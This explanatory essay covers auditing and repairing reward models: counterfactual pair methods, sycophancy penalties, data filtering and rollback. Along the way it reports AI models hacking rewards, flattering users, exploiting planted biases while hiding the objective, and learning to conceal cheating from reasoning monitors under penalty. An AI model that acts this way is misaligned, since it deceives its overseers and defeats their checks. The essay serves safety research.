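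The auditor then needs answers with and without the trait. The quick method is to sort existing answers into these two groups and compare their average rewards. The difference, called the reward gap, helps to predict whether a trait will spread but can't show whether the reward model responds to the trait itself. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of negative texts that also contain more typos. A reward model that penalises typos and ignores tone would seem to favour positive texts.

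Repairing a reward model requires knowing whether it rewards a trait itself or something that tends to occur with that trait. The auditor therefore builds counterfactual pairs, usually by asking a language model to rewrite an answer so that only the trait changes.

### Why auditors rewrite twice

Language models aren't very good at changing only one thing in a text. GPT-4o, for example, nearly always corrects typos, even when it was supposed to change something else. When Reber and colleagues had answers rewritten to reverse their sentiment and then rewritten again to restore it, the rewards did not return to their original distribution, so the rewriting had changed something besides sentiment.

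The auditor can fix this by comparing the rewrite with a rewrite of it, rather than with the original. Suppose a reward model adds 0.2 for a confident tone and 0.8 for clean spelling, and the auditor starts with a hedged answer full of typos.

| Version | Tone | Typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Hedged | Yes | 4.0 |
| Rewrite | Confident | No | 5.0 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Hedged | No | 4.8 |

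If the auditor compares the original with its rewrite, confidence seems to raise the score by 1.0. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct figure, 0.2, because neither has typos. The error can also go the other way. A confident original with typos would score 4.2 and its hedged rewrite 4.8, so confidence would seem to lower the score by 0.6. Comparing the hedged rewrite with a second, confident rewrite gives 0.2 again.

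Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right average if the accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the reward adds to the effect of the trait. Tone could easily break the first condition. Making an answer confident usually means deleting caveats, while making it hedged means adding them, so the confident version will tend to be shorter in both directions. Part of any apparent preference for confidence could then be a preference for short answers. An auditor can check for this by comparing the lengths of the two rewrites, and should do the same for any other trait that's easy to measure.

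Rewrites can also be incomplete. In one example from *RATE*, GPT-4o turned a film review from negative to positive by changing "worst movie" to "best movie", but kept the sentence where the reviewer gives the film a 2 instead of a 1. So somebody has to read a sample of the pairs.

### What the five-trait audit found

Bharadwaj and colleagues used double rewriting to build their pairs, then scored them with four reward models, all trained on the same public preference dataset. For each trait, people also judged 100 pairs, with three people voting on each pair.

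The audit produced two main measures. Skew is how often the reward model gives the higher score to the version with more of the trait. Miscalibration is how often the version it scores higher is not the one most of the human judges chose.

On average, the reward models scored the version with more of the trait higher in over 60% of pairs, and their choices differed from people's in 39.4%. For jargon and vagueness, they differed more than half the time. Across all the pairs, having more of a trait had a slight negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12) and a clear positive correlation with the reward model's (+0.36).

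The results varied widely between traits. The models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time, which was the strongest reported skew, but miscalibration was lowest for lists, at about 15%, because people liked them too. Measuring only skew would have made lists look like the worst problem.

Some of the disagreement also comes from human inconsistency, which an auditor can measure by having a second panel of people judge some of the same pairs. If the second panel disagrees with the first on 30% of those pairs, a reward model that disagrees with the first on 39% is only 9 points worse than the second panel.

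### A worked example

Suppose an auditor makes 400 counterfactual pairs for confident tone. The reward model scores the confident version higher in 280 of them (70%), and an independent panel prefers it in 192 (48%), a difference of 22 percentage points.

To work out the uncertainty, the auditor also has to know how often the two disagreed on the same pair. Here is one possibility.

| | Panel prefers confident | Panel prefers hedged | Total |
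|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model prefers confident | 156 | 124 | 280 |
| Reward model prefers hedged | 36 | 84 | 120 |
| Total | 192 | 208 | 400 |

Only the 124 and the 36 contribute to the difference, because in all other pairs the panel and the reward model made the same choice. With n pairs, and b and c as the two kinds of disagreement, the standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

which comes to about 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 16 to 28 points, and chance is not a believable explanation.

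That interval assumes the 400 pairs are independent. If the auditor wrote four pairs for each of 100 prompts, and results for the same prompt are correlated (at 0.5, say), the interval widens to roughly 13 to 31 points.

The result shows that the reward model favours the confident versions of these answers more than the panel does. The panel's 48% is compatible with no preference. The result doesn't show that the panel is right, and if the panel couldn't tell which answers were accurate, its indifference is a poor benchmark. The auditor also can't infer from this result what will happen on other kinds of prompts.

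The win rate also doesn't show how strongly the reward model favours confidence, because a lead of 0.01 counts as a win. The auditor should therefore report the average difference in reward as well. In the keyword experiment from *Alignment Tampering*, the version containing "AI" won 76.9% of pairs, with an average reward of 5.84 against 5.23. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts that, with a lead of 0.61, reviewers would choose that version about 65% of the time, which is a weaker preference than the win rate suggests.

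Finally, it can't by itself predict whether training will make the model more confident. The keyword became more common even under reward models that usually scored it lower, because it appeared in better answers.

### Traits nobody thought to list

Nobody at OpenAI would have included goblins in a list of suspected problems before a researcher happened to notice them. Several newer methods are therefore designed to generate such a list automatically.

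Some researchers test a metric by searching the preference data for features that affect which answer wins. Movva and colleagues turn each answer in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one embedding from the other. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes each difference using about four of 32 possible features. A language model describes each feature in words, and the researchers keep only the descriptions that hold up on new pairs. Finally, they estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant.

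In votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points, while headings, lists and bold text raised it by 19. In the Community Alignment dataset, an emphasis on sustainable options, which few people would have thought to test for, lowered the win rate by 34 points.

The method can also show which preferences a model cannot learn from a dataset. For example, a model cannot learn a preference about formality if the dataset has no mixed pairs for formality. A developer can check this before paying for any labels.

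The features are far from a complete explanation, as they achieved about two-thirds of a reward model's improvement over guessing. The researchers had also removed questions with objectively correct answers, so the method would probably miss a preference for wrong answers that sound right. In addition, the method finds only correlations. *UNMASK*, which searches a benchmark for similar patterns, found that apologetic refusals predicted the label on safety questions with an odds ratio of 161. The benchmark's makers could have intended this, since many dangerous requests deserve a refusal.

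Researchers can also examine the reward model directly. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) uses a language model to propose possible biases and refine them over several rounds. With this method, they found that a leading public reward model often favoured answers with redundant spacing or made-up content. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from OpenAI that uses reinforcement learning to turn a reward model into a rubric people can read.

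A readable explanation may still be wrong, so it needs its own test. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models' explanations of why a reward model preferred one answer to another. It added the feature each explanation cited to the losing answer, which should raise that answer's reward, and removed it from the winning answer, which should lower its reward. When GPT-4o wrote the explanations, only 35–38% passed both tests, depending on the reward model. The paper also trained its own explainer on the results of such tests, and the best versions reached 41–48%.

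Requiring both tests is sensible because a rewriter that improves every text it edits would make the first test easier for an explanation to pass and the second harder. An automatic search also needs a safeguard against false positives. If an auditor tests 100 harmless traits at the usual 5% threshold, about five will look like biases by chance.

### Can auditors find a planted objective?

To know how well an audit works, you need a case where somebody already knows the answer. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes one that Anthropic created. One team gave a language model a hidden fault, and four other teams had to find it without knowing what it was.

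The first team based the fault on 52 made-up biases that reward models supposedly have, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate and penalising answers that recommend seeing a doctor. It trained the model on fake articles and memos about these biases. It then trained the model to exploit 47 of them and to hide what it was doing when people asked.

The model also exploited the other five, although no training had rewarded that, and even exploited new biases that it read about during a conversation. It had learned to do whatever it believed reward models score highly. An audit of the metric therefore can't replace an audit of the model. The reward signal neither rewarded nor penalised the five untrained biases, so a perfect set of counterfactual pairs would have shown no preference in the signal for any of them, even though the model was exploiting all five.

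Three of the four teams found the hidden objective. All three could examine the model's internals and its training data, and succeeded by finding the small part of the data that described the biases. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, failed. The fastest team used sparse autoencoders, but Marks and colleagues later found that a simpler search of the data by embedding would have worked as well.

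This is encouraging for companies that audit their own models, but less so for outsiders, who usually have the same access as the fourth team. However, there were only four teams, and they differed in size and experience. The test may also have been too easy for the teams with data, because real biases come from thousands of slightly skewed comparisons rather than from documents that describe them. On the other hand, the model's training in hiding its habits may have made the test harder, since most models haven't had such training. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) have released a similar model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, so other researchers can now try their methods on it.

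### Keeping the audit independent

All of these tests depend on a judge that doesn't share the metric's faults, and such judges are hard to find. People favoured lists about as much as the reward models did. That is fine if the metric is meant to measure what people enjoy reading. But if it is meant to measure how much they understand or remember, a panel that votes for whatever looks organised will make the same mistake as the metric, and the auditor would do better to test readers on what they learned.

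Replacing the people with another AI may make this worse. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested three commercial language models as judges, which preferred the sycophantic version in about 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. If these models served as the independent panel, a reward model that chose flattery 80% of the time would seem well calibrated. A second reward model isn't a safe choice either. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten public reward models and found that they take on biases about human values from the language models they are built on. Two reward models from different companies may be built on the same language model and so share its biases.

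An audit also loses its independence once a developer trains against its result, because the audit then becomes part of the metric and Lindquist's warning applies to it too. GPT-5 raised this concern because OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward and then reported lower sycophancy.

Koretz advises making exams less predictable, for example by varying the question types from year to year. He quotes Eric Hanushek's suggestion to draw each pupil's questions at random from a very large bank. Similarly, auditors of a reward model could change the prompts, rewriting instructions and judges between audits, and keep some pairs away from everyone who works on training. Hidden golden questions also rely on unpredictability.

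Using new questions makes it harder to compare one audit with the next, since the questions themselves could change the result. Test designers have usually preferred to keep their questions similar for that reason, but Koretz argues that under pressure this produces "more precise but often badly misleading" estimates.

An audit also needs permission. One district withdrew from the 1991 study a few weeks before testing because it would have faced political risk if anyone identified it, and Koretz notes that policymakers usually have no incentive to make such studies possible. A team that has just launched a model because it scored well may also be reluctant to allow an audit.

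## What breaks a loop once an audit has found it?

In a feedback loop, reviewers have a preference, the reward signal learns it, training acts on the reward, and the model's outputs return as new ratings or data. A developer can break the loop at any of these points. This stops the unintended behaviour from growing but doesn't remove what the model learned in earlier rounds, as with the goblins in GPT-5.5.

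### Changing the reviewers' incentives

If raters approve confident answers because those answers are quick to check, the company can stop rewarding speed. It could pay by the hour, allow more time per task, or tie a bonus to test questions with known answers, in which the confident answer is wrong. This addresses the cause but takes time, because the company must then collect new labels, train a new reward model and run reinforcement learning again. Nobody seems to have published measurements of how such a change affects the finished model.

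Old labels also dilute the effect of a fix. Suppose a shortcut had cut the win rate of better, hedged answers against confident ones from 70% to 35%, and a new pay scheme restores careful work completely. If the company adds the new labels to the old ones, the new labels must make up 43% of the total before hedged answers win half of these comparisons. Discarding all the old labels would throw away many sound judgements about other things. It may be cheaper to relabel only the pairs that compare a hedged answer with a confident one, since only those pairs affect the reward gap.

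To reduce flattery, a company could stop asking people to rate answers to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this would make reward models less sycophantic. It would probably remove only part of the bias, since raters may also prefer a supportive answer out of sympathy for a user whose belief they don't share.

Shapira and colleagues also see their results as support for replacing human judgements with explicit rules or oversight by AI. Using an AI judge replaces the reviewers' biases with its own, and the AI judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested preferred flattery much more often than people did.

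### The smallest correction to the reward

A developer can also leave the labels alone and subtract something from the reward. Shapira and colleagues worked out how much. They require that, after training, the model agrees with a user's false belief no more often than it did before. Many models would meet that requirement, including useless ones, so they look for the one closest to what ordinary training would have produced, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Developers can get this model by subtracting the same amount from the reward of every agreeing answer to a given prompt:

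penalty = (1/β) × ln(M₁ / M₀), or zero if that is negative

As before, β is the optimisation pressure, M₁ is the average of e^(βr) among agreeing answers, and M₀ is the same average among correcting answers.

Suppose 20% of a model's answers to some prompt agree with the user's mistake. Half of these get a reward of 1 and half get 3, while every correction gets 1. With β = 1, M₁ is about 11.4 and M₀ is about 2.7, so the penalty is ln(11.4/2.7), or about 1.43.

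| Reward used in training | Share of agreeing answers after training |
|---|---|
| Original reward | 51% |
| Agreeing answers lose 1.0 (the reward gap) | 28% |
| Agreeing answers lose 1.43 | 20% |

A penalty of 1.43 on agreeing answers brings agreement back to exactly 20% and leaves the ranking of answers within each group unchanged. Subtracting only the reward gap isn't enough, because training puts extra weight on the agreeing answers that score 3.

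The right penalty depends on how hard the developer trains. At β = 3 it would be 1.77, and a developer that kept the old penalty of 1.43 would see agreement rise to 41%. The penalty is zero when training would reduce agreement anyway, as in the earlier example where a few corrections had very high scores and β was 0.5.

This result is theoretical, and Shapira and colleagues leave it to later work to measure whether the smallest correction does better than a cruder one. The correction also only prevents flattery from increasing. If the starting model already flatters people, as GPT-4o did before its April update, the corrected model will flatter them just as much. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation and might not carry over to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts with a false belief. This penalty keeps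 average agreement from rising, but agreement can still rise on some prompts if it falls on others.

The penalty also needs a detector to identify which answers agree. Shapira and colleagues warn that any real detector will make mistakes, for example when an answer endorses a belief through selective framing, and that training may exploit those mistakes. Suppose the detector in the example misses a tenth of the agreeing answers. With the penalty of 1.43, detected agreement falls from 18% of answers to 17%, but undetected agreement grows from 2% to 8%. The developer would see a slight improvement, although actual agreement had risen from 20% to 25%.

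Papadatos and Freedman (2024) tested an earlier penalty of this kind in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognise sycophantic answers from a reward model's internal activity, and subtracted the probe's score from the reward. Then they had a language model give feedback on 300 poems, once with no opinion from the user, once after the user claimed to like the poem, and once after the user claimed to dislike it. GPT-4 judged which feedback was most positive.

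When best-of-N selection used the original reward, the feedback followed the user's opinion more closely as N grew, up to 32. With the corrected reward, it followed that opinion less closely. This is good evidence that penalties can work, but it doesn't test the formula, because Papadatos and Freedman set the penalty's size by a rule of thumb, making it vary about three-quarters as much as the reward. The language model also never trained against the probe, so it had no chance to learn to evade it. Papadatos and Freedman caution that probes can be brittle, and the method requires access to the reward model's internals.

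### Retraining the reward model on corrected pairs

A penalty offsets the reward model's fault but leaves it in place. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to remove the fault by retraining the reward model on pairs in which the answer with the trait loses. For jargon, they took comparisons where neither answer had any and had GPT-4o add some to the losing answer. The reward model then learned to score the original winner above the loser with added jargon. They mixed in ordinary comparisons so that the artificial pairs wouldn't dominate the training data.

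| Trait | Change in miscalibration (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |

On average, miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, so the reward models still disagreed with people on nearly a third of the pairs. They also still chose the version with more of the trait more often than people did, though the average gap fell by about half, from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points.

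Overcorrection made the results for sycophancy and lists worse. The reward models had favoured sycophantic answers less often than people did, and lists about as often, so there was no excess to remove. Since the answer with the trait is the rejected one in every new pair, the training probably teaches a reward model to penalise the trait rather than ignore it. Developers should therefore use this repair only for traits that an audit has shown to be over-rewarded.

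Scores on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, hardly changed, though Bharadwaj and colleagues call the test a coarse measure of practical usefulness. The trade-off was clearer in the experiments by Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, where the reward models that limited the use of the keyword "AI" also produced smaller gains in quality.

### Changing the training step

A developer who can't fix the reward can train on it less. Under weak pressure, halving β roughly halves the category's growth in each round, but it also halves the reward's benefits. If the loop continues for enough rounds, training less only delays the problem.

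Penalising distance from the starting model more heavily can also have side effects. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments in which open models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. With a distance penalty they still did, but their written reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem. Perhaps honest-looking reasoning was an easy way for the models to stay close to the starting model.

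Inoculation prompting changes the training prompt rather than the reward. During training, developers add an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, and they leave it out when people use the model. The model can then learn the behaviour as a response to that instruction instead of as a general habit. According to *how hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*, an instruction to write code that passes the given test but fails on most other inputs significantly reduced cheating on a basic set of coding tasks. The paper also notes that the tasks tested so far are simple.

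Anthropic tried the method on more realistic coding tasks in 2025, and *reward hacking without egregious misalignment in an rl only* lists it as one of three measures that worked, along with preventing the cheating and giving the model varied safety training. The aim was to keep cheating from turning into wider misbehaviour, which isn't quite the same as stopping a habit from spreading.

In their goblin experiment, Zhao and colleagues did roughly the opposite of inoculation. Before fine-tuning, they removed the instruction to mention a goblin. If they had kept it in the training data, the models might have learned only to follow the instruction.

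Knowing which part of the training favours the trait helps developers choose between these repairs. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring this. The paper came out in December 2026, so developers have had little time to use the framework for repairs.

### How a penalty can hide a fault

In a small training run that was not part of any production model, Google accidentally applied a penalty to a model's written reasoning, the text it produces before its answer. The penalty was for taking shortcuts. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

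| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Shortcut-related wording in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with shortcuts | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the features of the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were about 126 at the end, of which 46 were unmentioned, up from 11. Counting words alone would have made the penalty look very successful. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, the wording stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change in wording.

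In experiments at OpenAI, described in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found that penalising suspicious reasoning improved a coding agent at first. With more training, however, the agent kept cheating and stopped revealing its intent in its reasoning.

A penalty on detected cheating can fall because the model cheats less or because the detector catches less of it, and training reinforces whichever is easier to reach. Developers should therefore keep some measures out of training, even though a good measure could also have improved the model as part of the reward. Losing a measure can leave more cheating undetected. In the same research, a monitor that could read the agent's reasoning caught 95% of two widespread forms of cheating, compared with 60% for a monitor that saw only its actions.

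Keeping a measure out of the reward doesn't fully protect it, because developers also use measures to choose between models. Suppose a company tries 20 repairs, none of which works, and tests each on a fresh set of pairs with a standard error of 3 percentage points. The best of them will appear to have reduced the bias by between 5 and 6 points, by luck. Baker and colleagues raise a related worry that fixing only the flaws a monitor finds might push a model towards flaws the monitor misses, though they had no evidence of this.

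### Filtering the outputs that later models learn from

Deleting outputs with the trait once they have entered the data for a later model works less well than one would expect. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on about 25,000 examples and studied seven habits, such as using bold text and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each habit, they scored how much each example seemed to contribute to it, removed the top 10% or 25%, and trained again.

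Removing the training examples that seemed most responsible for a behaviour rarely worked better than removing examples at random, except when the behaviour was refusing harmful requests. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained anything like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the 10% that seemed most responsible for the phrase didn't make it less common. In another test, Rosser and Lee deleted the asterisks that mark bold text from the training data, and the model used bold text in as many answers as before.

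Filtering worked when the bad data had a narrow source. Rosser and Lee trained a model on 6,000 ordinary conversations and 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, and it gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Another language model then picked 6,000 examples to delete, 97% of which were financial advice, and a model trained on the rest gave no misaligned answers. Deleting 6,000 examples at random only reduced the rate to 13.9%.

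Rosser and Lee suspect that most of the seven habits were already part of an assistant persona in the starting model, and that almost any fine-tuning brings this persona out. Training on coding problems alone brought back most of the habits. Their experiment used a small sample of the original data and LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small number of added weights. Filtering may therefore do better in full-scale training.

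The habit may also come from the model that wrote the examples. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied three odd traits in Google's Gemini: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and a willingness to blackmail in a contrived test. Negative emotion depended less on which model had written the examples. For the other two traits, they found small sets of prompts where having a different model write the answers removed the trait, but deleting the prompts didn't. A company whose old model has an unwanted habit may therefore do better to replace that model's outputs than to delete some of them.

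A model may pass on a habit through outputs that don't show it. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a model with a preference for dolphins paraphrased other texts, and a second model was trained on the paraphrases. Despite strict filtering, the second model's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the texts had nothing to do with dolphins and by 18.1 when they contradicted the preference. Filtering out a word such as "goblin" would not stop this kind of transfer. The paper instead suggests recording where data came from and testing the model that produced it.

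So far, the evidence for this hidden transfer comes mainly from pairs of identical models, so data from a different model may be safer. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that the effect depends on the fine-tuning method. If it's right, companies that train all of a model's weights face less risk.

### Returning to an earlier model or retiring the metric

Once a model has learned the habit, the developer may have to go back to a saved version from before it appeared and repeat the later training with a repaired reward. In Roe and colleagues' work, the traits mostly stopped growing when each cycle restarted from the original weights. But it's easy not to go back far enough, as when OpenAI restored a March version of GPT-4o that also flattered people.

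Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* suggests that returning a model to its state just before reinforcement learning may do little to remove an unintended trait. The researchers compared two production Gemini models with versions that had only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The versions behaved very similarly on most safety-related tests, including one that measured cheating on a programming task. The researchers don't claim that this holds for other companies' models. Developers can check their own by testing saved versions, from latest to earliest, until the trait disappears, which takes far less compute than retraining from the wrong version.

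Some metrics aren't worth repairing, because correcting a metric for one trait helps only if the rest of the score still tracks quality. To check this, an auditor can take pairs of the current model's outputs that are alike in that trait and see how often an independent judge prefers the one with the higher score. If the judge prefers it only about half the time, the metric no longer distinguishes good outputs from bad ones, and more training on it will mostly amplify other flaws. The company should then stop using the metric as a reward, though it may still help find answers that someone should inspect, as a thumbs-down does.

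### Auditing the repair

A repaired metric will usually do well on the test that guided the repair, so the second audit needs evidence that the repair didn't use. Papadatos and Freedman's experiment was partly independent in this way, since the penalty came from a probe and the result came from GPT-4's comparisons of the feedback. Bharadwaj and colleagues' test was less independent because GPT-4o wrote both the answers for the audit and the altered answers in the new training data. The reward models may therefore have partly learned to recognise GPT-4o's way of adding jargon. Testing them on pairs written by people or by another model would show how much of the improvement remains.

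Before the repair begins, the auditor should choose the prompts, the judges and the standard for success, and should not share them with the repair team. The audit should cover the retrained model's outputs as well as the metric's scores, and it should measure the target quality directly. A model that flatters less but gives vaguer answers may not be an improvement. At Google, the wording of the reasoning hid a problem that was visible in the features of the solutions.

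An auditor needs a large sample to detect a rare trait. If 1,000 answers contain no goblins, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, the auditor would need about 30,000 answers without a goblin.

A single audit straight after the repair may also be too early to show whether the trait is coming back. In the praise example, the share of answers with praise grew by about 24% per round at first, so it would take just over three rounds to double from a very low level. Repeating the audit after each of the next few rounds would show any such growth, and measuring the reward gap on the new model's outputs could give an earlier warning.
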